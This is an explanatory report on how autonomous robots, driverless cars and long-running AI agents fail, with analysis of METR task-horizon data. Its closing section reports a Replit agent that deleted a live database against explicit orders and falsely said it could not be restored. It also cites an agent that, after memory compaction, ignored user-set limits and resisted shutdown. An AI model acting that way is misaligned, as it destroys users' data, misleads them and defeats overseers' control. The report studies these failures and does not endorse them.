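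For the second mission, on 16 February, people again programmed the route. The vehicle circled at the starting point while they checked its readings, and then the ship signalled it to go. From there it had to operate alone. It was programmed to turn round if it met an obstacle, and it had an abort mode for serious faults. The ship tracked it until it was about 2 kilometres under the ice, then left to do other work.

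Six hours after the start, the ship returned and heard Autosub2's emergency beacon sounding every minute instead of every ten, which signalled an abort. The vehicle had stopped about 14 kilometres in, within 200 metres of its planned track. Five days later it had apparently not moved. It had cost £1.5 million, according to *The ice pack may shut the door in our face* (Fazackerley, 2005).

The board of inquiry could not examine the vehicle, so it estimated how likely each explanation was. In the *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (2006), Strutt judges an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. The vehicle's beacon had gone off, but an electrical failure could have triggered it as well as an abort command. The board put the probability of a manufacturing or assembly fault at 52%, a maintenance fault at 25%, a design fault at 14%, an operational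 cause at 7% and an outside cause at 1%. It drew particular attention to the vehicle's many electrical connectors. It considered the engineering generally sound, but called it a major management weakness that the designers had no formal procedure for assessing reliability or technical risk.

Software might have helped Autosub2 if an abort command stopped it, but could not have saved it if the power failed. Fazackerley reports that the vehicle tried to float to the surface, which is sensible in open water but cannot work under an ice shelf. If its motor still worked, it might have done better to turn round and head for the open sea despite the fault. The vehicle would have had to choose between these two risks itself, because nobody was in contact with it.

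By the board's figures, the probability of this possibility is at most one half. It is lower if the fault that caused the abort would also have stopped the vehicle on the 14 kilometres back. More careful assembly and testing could have helped in either case. The board recommended a reliability analysis before any future expedition. Griffiths and Trembanis later asked experts how likely each known fault of the next vehicle, Autosub3, was to cause its loss.

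### Ran under Thwaites Glacier

Ran was a seven-metre underwater vehicle belonging to the University of Gothenburg. In January 2024 it was on its second visit to Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica, where researchers used it to study how the ice melts from below.

Ran's operators already knew the danger. The ice above the vehicle was 200 to 500 metres thick, they had no continuous contact with Ran, and often nobody knew what the underside of a glacier looked like until a vehicle had been there. The University of Gothenburg's *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier* describes how they built up to the hardest dives, starting near the seabed outside the ice and only later going close beneath it. They programmed each route in advance, and Ran used its own navigation system to follow it and return to open water.

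Ran completed several dives that month, but on the last dive planned for the expedition, it did not arrive at the rendezvous. The ship interrupted its journey home, and the crew searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing.

Nobody knows why Ran was lost. Anna Wåhlin, the oceanographer who led the project, suspects that it got into trouble and that something then prevented it from getting out. The cause could have been a collision, a navigation error or a broken motor, and better decisions on board would help with some of these more than others. The loss is therefore not evidence for or against reasoning about risk on board. Autosub2's operators could at least learn from its beacon where it was and roughly what state it was in, but Ran's operators learned little that would help them estimate the danger of the next dive.

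The team had, however, accepted the danger beforehand. Wåhlin said they knew Ran would probably be lost eventually, and that she preferred this to letting it gather dust in a garage. Her reasoning makes sense for a research vehicle, because its value lies in the measurements it makes, and some of the most useful ones are in places where it may not survive.

Insurance and a donation are paying for a replacement, Ran II. The University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says that delivery is expected in winter 2026/27 and that the new vehicle will have better navigation and "more robust decision support for emergencies". Kongsberg, the manufacturer, promises the same improvements. Neither the university nor Kongsberg explains what the vehicle will do differently when something goes wrong, so it is too early to say whether it would be more likely to survive in Ran's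 position.

### What the cases share and where they differ

In each case, the operators knew the general hazard, because they had dealt with soft sand, cracked wheels and vehicles out of reach under ice before. They lacked some local fact, such as which patch of soil was only a crust, and onboard software would usually have lacked it too.

Both robots on Mars were lost partly because they had been running for so long. Spirit was dragging a wheel that had failed long after the rover's planned 90-sol mission, and Ingenuity reached the ripples only because it had survived so many flights. Autosub2 stopped within six hours of setting out, and its distance from help mattered more than how long it had been running.

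The cases also differ in who could still have changed the outcome, and how long they had to do it.

| Robot | Last known decision that might have prevented or limited the damage | Who made it | Time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit | Trying to drive out in early May 2009 | Operators | Days |
| Curiosity | Continuing over sharp rocks in 2013 | Operators | Months |
| Ingenuity | Flying on over the ripples after Flight 70 | Operators | Days or weeks |
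| Autosub2 | Floating up instead of heading back, if it had power | Software on board | No contact with the ship |
| Ran | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Radio delay prevents operators from steering robots on Mars in real time, but they have plenty of time to think between drives or flights. A vehicle under ice may have to handle a fault hours before anyone hears of it. This makes the argument for reasoning about risk on board stronger under ice, although the evidence is weaker because the cause of one loss is uncertain and the cause of the other is unknown.

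Five well-known accidents are little evidence of how often such machines fail. Griffiths and Trembanis report that operators lost eight of the first ten Seagliders, a type of underwater glider, but only two of the next twelve. They also believed that operators had not permanently lost any of about 150 vehicles made by another company, Hydroid, some of which had worked under sea ice.

A list of accidents also leaves out the ones that software prevented. In Curiosity's first seven years, operators sent it 738 drives, and its fault protection prevented or cut short 116 of them, 63 because of limits on the rover's motion. On one of these drives, its right wheels were in sand and its left wheels were on firmer ground, similar to how Spirit had soft soil under only one side. The wheels slipped by up to 78%, the rover swung off its heading, and the software stopped it. Rankin and colleagues cannot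 tell how many of the 63 drives would have ended badly without the limits. People chose these limits as fixed numbers before each drive, which is much simpler than having the rover weigh probabilities itself.

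## What has gone wrong with robots and driverless cars among people?

A robot in an office can ask the nearest person for help, and if it breaks down, someone can repair it. Engineers can therefore let it fail and count the failures. People can also reach a driverless car, but it moves fast enough to hurt someone before help arrives.

### Robots in offices and care homes

The STRANDS project deployed wheeled robots four times in 2014 and 2015. Two deployments were in offices, where the robots looked for anything unusual, such as an open fire exit, and two were in a care home in Vienna, where they guided visitors and showed residents the daily menu. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports 43 separate runs totalling 104 days and 116 kilometres, the longest being the 28-day run mentioned earlier.

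The researchers ended a run when the robot failed and couldn't recover, or when an expert had to step in without the robot asking. Help that people on site could easily give, such as a push away from a table, did not end a run. A robot could have a long run by standing still, so they also measured how much of its permitted working time it spent on tasks. The figure was 51% in the deployment with the 28-day run and 18% in the worst one.

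In 2015 the robots made 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures over about 68 kilometres, roughly one every 30 metres. About 39% succeeded. An attempt counted as unsuccessful if another failure followed within a minute or a metre, so one awkward corner could produce many attempts. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a switch cut its motors and it had to ask passers-by to push it clear, which worked 177 times out of 325. When a robot was stuck on carpet, it drove its motors harder, which worked only 16 times out of 263.

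But other faults ended most of the runs. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the team's own software, four because of other faults in hardware or software, and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands. In 2014, the team aimed for a 15-day run but reached only seven days, mostly because its software crashed or locked up.

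The designers had foreseen that a robot would get stuck and might then not get back to its charger. They marked areas it had to avoid and gave it a list of ways to recover. The robot also recorded how often it got through each part of a route and how long that took, then preferred routes that were quick and usually worked. This is a simple form of reasoning about known risks, and it suits a robot whose failures do little harm and happen often enough for it to learn from them. This reasoning can't help with a broken power cable, because the robot has no decision to make.

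The robots in another project, CoBot, had no arms, so they asked people nearby to press lift buttons or put things in their baskets, as *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) describes. *Setting Up the Beam for Human-Centered Service Tasks* (2017) calls this "symbiotic autonomy", meaning that the robot considers its own limitations and asks for help before it fails. Hawes and colleagues report that four CoBots covered 1,006 kilometres over three years, in 3,199 runs that averaged 23 minutes. The CoBots couldn't charge themselves, so no run could last more than a few hours. Their record is good evidence that asking for help works in a busy building, but it doesn't show much about how robots manage alone for long periods.

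A later robot, Sobi, did charge itself. Stuede, Westermann and colleagues (2021) report in *Sobi* that the robot patrolled 66.6 kilometres indoors over 16 days, with software that monitored its components and restored the ones that failed.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

A car travelling at 44 miles an hour can't wait for help the way a robot stuck on a carpet can. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel, when it hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did in the seconds before the crash.

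The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then switched repeatedly between the two before classifying her as a bicycle. Each time it changed the label, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore couldn't detect that she was crossing, and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It didn't predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

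Uber had designed the software to wait one second when avoiding a collision needed very hard braking, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, although the software gave no alert. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to make it less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

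This left the operator as the main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a video on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The NTSB calculates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. It names the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but also blames Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little to keep operators attentive. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely checked the video from inside the cars.

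Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber knew that people might cross the road away from crosswalks. It trained operators to expect this, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. But it had not designed the software to allow for the possibility that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might intend to cross. Its design was also safe only if the operator was very likely to be watching at the critical moment, and Uber misjudged that probability. Uber had warnings from 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals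 Lax Attitude*. Most were minor, but in one a safety driver had to take over to avoid a head-on collision.

Perception also failed, since the software never identified a pedestrian, but the software could still have reasoned about the risk. For more than four seconds, it was tracking something near the car's path that it couldn't identify, and it could have slowed down for that reason alone. A car that did this for every unclear object would be slow and annoying, which is close to the problem Uber was trying to avoid. But easing off the accelerator is much less disruptive than an emergency stop, so the software could have done it on much weaker evidence.

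After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for people crossing the road anywhere. It also phased out the one-second wait and let the car brake hard to soften a collision.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), went further and ran cars with nobody inside. On the evening of 2 October 2023, one of them hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's response, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) combines the reports into one timeline and advises readers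 to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman enters the crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car speeds up as she crosses its lane, because the software predicts that she will be clear in time. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her. |
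| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. Braking now would still avoid her. |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car, which is still moving. |
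| 5.8 | A wheel slips because of her legs, and the software begins to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 6 metres from where it first stopped. |

According to Exponent, the car moved the second time because its software had wrongly detected a side impact. Without that error, the software would have made an emergency stop instead of ordering a stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on the map, so the software moved the car to look for an acceptable place to stop. Engineers call the intended stopped state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash, which need not be the least dangerous option.

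Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman. Koopman accepts that the Nissan started the accident, but argues that a pedestrian stranded in traffic was already a warning, and the software did not respond to it. Cruise had not planned for a person being thrown from one lane into another. Staff later dismissed tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical".

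The dragging is harder to excuse. Even Exponent says that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Perception failed here too, because the software was not tracking the woman under the car, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. But the software had enough information to keep the car where it was. The car had just hit something, and the software had correctly identified a pedestrian directly ahead 0.3 seconds before the impact.

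The choice strongly favoured waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that only one collision in a thousand leaves a person under the car, and that the car waits ten seconds after every collision for remote staff to look. A thousand waits would block a lane for less than three hours in total and save one person from being dragged. Another vehicle may hit a stationary car, though, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise because its stalled cars obstructed traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. If so, the designers paid more attention to a frequent nuisance than to a rare injury, a misjudgement of severity that better reasoning about risk could have corrected.

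The remote staff did not solve the problem either. They connected within five seconds, which is fast for a person, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving. Koopman reports that they saw and heard the collision, yet the company's response team in San Francisco took more than six hours to establish that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise kept its other cars, which ran the same software, on the road and recalled 950 vehicles a month later.

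### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has a much larger fleet, so the same mistake can happen many times. Its recalls are mostly software updates, since it owns the cars.

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases in which Waymo cars had passed such buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May. Nobody was hurt. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA),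 opened an investigation in October, and Waymo filed a recall of about 3,000 cars in December.

The cars had often detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it before driving on. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation from the recall documents. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could treat a car waiting for a bus as being in the bus's way, and drive on. This may not explain every case, because the recall covers software released from 20 August and Atlanta's count goes back to May.

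In the cases Waymo does explain, the company had foreseen the hazard and the car had perceived it. The software then gave too much weight to delaying a bus and too little to the chance that a child would step out. Waymo said in its defence that the sensors that detect people kept working as the car drove past. But a sensor can't see a child behind a bus, which is why the law requires cars to stop. A fixed rule to stay stopped until the bus's lights go off would have been safer than letting the software weigh the delay against the danger, so more elaborate reasoning about risk was unnecessary here.

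Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025 and told KSAT that they now did better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district then recorded at least one more violation, in early December, and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. Wilkins (2025), in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, reports that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused.

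In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is also investigating how the cars behave around school buses.

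### Power cuts, floods and closed lanes

During widespread power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026). Stopping is usually a reasonable fallback for a single car, but cars with the same software are likely to stop for the same reason at the same time, and together they can block streets that people need in an emergency. No car can estimate this harm from its own surroundings alone. Power cuts are foreseeable, and the mistake was probably to underestimate how much harm many stopped cars could do together.

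On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph limit. Floodwater from a creek swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty car had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April. IBTimes UK reports that the software could detect standing water and slow down, but on faster roads it still let the car drive into the water.

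Of all these failures, this one is the best argument for having the car itself reason about risk. The designers had foreseen floods and the car could detect the water, so the software was wrong only about how bad the outcome could be. Slowing down makes most collisions less severe, but it doesn't stop a car from floating away. As a temporary remedy, Waymo updated its maps and restricted where the cars could go in heavy rain, so people took over a decision that the software had made badly.

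Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports at least 13 cases of driverless Waymo cars entering closed construction zones on freeways in and around Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it worked on a fix. After they returned, eight more incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November 2026. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, explains that the cars had not correctly recognised lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo tightened its limits on 6 November, but three more cars drove into a construction area three days later.

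In this case, the problem began with perception. Software that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will calculate a low risk, and a stricter risk limit won't change its route. Waymo had certainly foreseen the hazard by the autumn, since it had already recalled cars for almost the same thing. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California banned the cars from its freeways in mid-November, and that Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country.

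On 19 November, Waymo filed one recall over the closed lanes and another over a collision on 8 May 2026. Before the collision, a police officer directing traffic had signalled the car to stop, and it did. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes how passing traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction. The software had recognised the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight.

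Uber's and Cruise's software had failed in a similar way. Uber's discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever her label changed, and Cruise's lost track of a woman it had correctly identified moments before the impact. In all three cases, the software failed to keep useful information in its *state* and acted without it. A planner can account for the chance that a hidden person is still there only if its state includes that person.

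In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA and the NTSB are both investigating. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. That may be true, but once the child ran out, the car could do little except brake. The software had made the decision about risk earlier, when it set a speed of 17 mph next to a parked car that could hide a child.

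### How do driverless cars compare with human drivers?

Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that pace, a mistake that happens once in a million miles will happen about a hundred times a year.

Waymo claims that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also cites the company's claim of 80% fewer crashes with any injury. NPR reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the view that the cars are safer than human drivers.

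These percentages depend heavily on the human benchmark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 0.2 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or 20 over 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars had two over the same distance, their rate would be 90% lower. If the right benchmark for the same streets and times of day were 0.1, the same two crashes would mean a reduction of 80%, and one more crash would lower it to 70%. The cars would still be much safer than human drivers, so doubts about the benchmark weaken the exact figure more than the conclusion.

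Data from smaller fleets can't support even that conclusion. The collision in San Francisco was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles, a rate of about 0.2 per million miles. But with only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.005 to 1.1. Estimating the rate of rarer outcomes, such as deaths, takes far more miles.

A more serious criticism is that crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that happens not to hurt anyone. None of the reported school-bus violations in Austin and Atlanta or the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 caused an injury, so they do not count in Waymo's injury figures. A car can be safer than a person on average and still be worse in one situation. To show that its cars are better than people around school buses, Waymo would need to compare their rates of illegal passing per stopped bus encountered.

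## What goes wrong when software agents run for hours or days?

Waymo can count its crashes per million miles. For software agents, researchers instead measure the length of the tasks an agent can finish, using the time a person would need for the same work. These measurements show how often agents fail as tasks get longer, but not how much damage a failure does, because a test gives the same score to an agent that gives up and an agent that wipes a disk. The evidence about damage comes mostly from incidents on real systems.

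### How an agent works through a long task

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns a model into an agent. The model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again. A program called the harness runs this loop, turning the model's text into commands and the results back into text. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to tools such as a web browser or a database.

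Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why an online shop has become slow. The harness sends the model the request and a list of tools, and the model returns a command to read the server's log. The harness runs the command, adds the log to its record of the work, and sends the record to the model, which might then return a command to read the database settings. After a few hours, the record can contain hundreds of commands and their results.

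This record is a large part of the agent's *state*, and anything dropped from it may no longer influence what the agent does. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record gets too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, which engineers call compaction. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) warns that the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting", and the agent then carries on without it. In a similar fault, the software in Uber's test car discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions.

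Mistakes also have more time to spread in long tasks. Reid and colleagues point out that programming errors tend to surface quickly, because someone can run the program and see whether it works. In long-range planning, there may be nothing to check a plan against, and every later step builds on any early error. An agent that misreads the shop's log in the first ten minutes could spend the next five hours repairing the wrong part of the system.

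### Actions that cannot be undone

A filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but Li and colleagues note that it is too late to filter an action once an agent has deleted a file, sent an email or made a payment. The most common mistake they describe in carrying out such actions is getting a detail wrong, such as the recipient of an email or the account for a transfer. An agent can make this mistake even when its plan is reasonable.

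How permanent an action is depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file does little harm if it was backed up that morning, but can destroy years of work if there is no backup. A bank may be able to reverse a mistaken payment if someone reports it in time. A company can take down a page that its agent published by mistake, but not the copies readers have made. Engineers can often restore a live system's old settings within minutes, although customers who couldn't order in the meantime may have gone elsewhere. An agent needs to know which systems are live and what has a backup to tell a harmless command from a disastrous one. This information may not be in its record.

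Li and colleagues cite ToolEmu, a 2024 benchmark in which even the safest agent made mistakes of this kind 23.9% of the time. ToolEmu estimates that 68.8% of the failures it identified could happen in the real world. Models have improved much since then, and the benchmark was built around risky situations, so these figures are a poor guide to how often today's agents cause damage in ordinary work.

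### How long a task can agents finish?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains its method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take, or estimates the time where it has no reliable record. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

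The 50% horizon has risen quickly. It was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR (2026) had enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

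METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

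A 12-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can safely run by itself. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts a thousand one-hour problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent that answers customers' requests for a month may never face a long task in METR's sense. Its risk builds up from one short task to the next, as it did for the inspection robot.

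METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences, which includes automatic scoring and the absence of other agents. Very few of the tasks are "punishing", meaning that a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt. An agent can therefore do well on them by trying something, seeing it fail and trying again, but this habit is dangerous on a live database.

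OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of the company's own research tasks that agents completed by themselves. Between March and October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

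Agents also do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Deciding whether an action is too dangerous often takes similar judgment, and an agent may get no feedback on its decision until something goes wrong. The ability to complete long programming tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can weigh risks well.

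### Does the risk build up minute by minute?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for METR's results. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the time a person would need. This is the survival formula from the inspection robot applied within a single task. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

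S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord attributes this to a long task being a chain of smaller ones that must all go right, and to agents not being very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under this model, the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, because setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322T. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data Ord used, the horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the measurements are.

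Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, measured | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, if the failure rate were constant | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 3.1 |
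| Claude Opus 4.5, if the failure rate fell with k = 0.6 | 4 h 49 min | 44 min | 6.6 |

The last row uses a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k determines how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. A new analysis of METR's data found k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). But Opus 4.5's k was similar to other models', so k doesn't explain its unusually large gap. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise because there is little data on any single model.

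OpenAI's figures are also evidence against a constant failure rate. Its longer tasks take roughly twice as long as its shorter ones, so with a constant failure rate, a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks should fall to 21% on the longer ones. OpenAI reported 35%. In March, the success rate should have fallen from 23% to 5%, but OpenAI reported 13%. If the longer tasks do take twice as long, both results fit a k between 0.4 and 0.5.

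The choice of curve matters most at the high reliability that unsupervised work needs. If an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours fails at a constant rate, it has a 99% chance of finishing a task of about ten minutes. On a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6, it has the same chance only if the task takes about 37 seconds. Ord notes that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull curve does, and that the data can't settle which is right. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100 therefore has to test it on the actual job.

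### Why a falling curve can mislead

A falling k can appear even when each task has a constant failure rate, if some tasks are harder than others, much as a mix of sound and weak axles changed the odds for the inspection robots. So a falling k does not by itself show that an agent becomes safer the longer it works. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. It would complete 59% of one-hour tasks and 47% of two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate for all tasks would give 59% squared, or 35%, for the two-hour tasks. Ord had already mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

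Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this ambiguity affects the kind of curve METR uses. Whenever the 50% horizon is at least four times the 80% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce exactly the same curve. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, which rules out a single failure rate for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate.

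METR reports that when GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had a 50% chance of success, six runs would all succeed on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Success therefore depends heavily on which task the agent gets, and a second attempt at a task it has failed is less likely to succeed than an average attempt.

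Zhao tests this by measuring how much an agent's horizon shrinks when it must succeed twice in a row. If the agent's failure rate stays constant or falls during a task, the horizon should shrink by at least half. For five leading models in METR's older data, it shrank by less than half, which suggests that the failure rate rises as the task goes on. However, this result depends on the runs being independent, and the time people take on a task may be only a loose measure of how hard it is for an agent. In the newer data, the result also depends on how METR obtained those times.

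*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that doesn't require risk to build up during a task. It treats each attempt as a match between the agent and the task, as in chess ratings, with longer tasks as stronger opponents. In the simplest version, the chance of success is T/(T + t), where t is the task's length and T is the agent's 50% horizon, which makes the 50% horizon exactly four times the 80% horizon. This fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results slightly better than Ord's model does, but neither model can explain Opus 4.5's.

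These explanations call for different precautions. If the failure rate rises because errors build up in the record, it would help to divide the work into shorter parts and check each one before starting the next. If some tasks are beyond the agent's ability, it should recognise them early and turn them down. METR's data don't yet show which precaution would prevent more failures.

### Three incidents on real systems

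In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. It then deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin described the incident in posts on X as it unfolded. The agent told him it couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones.

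The agent also told Lemkin that it had "panicked". This is not reliable evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the actual cause.

Losing an instruction can have similar results. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 account by Yue of an agent that took destructive actions after a routine compaction of its memory, with no attack on the system. The summary had dropped a safety instruction, and the agent ignored limits that the user had explicitly set and resisted being shut down.

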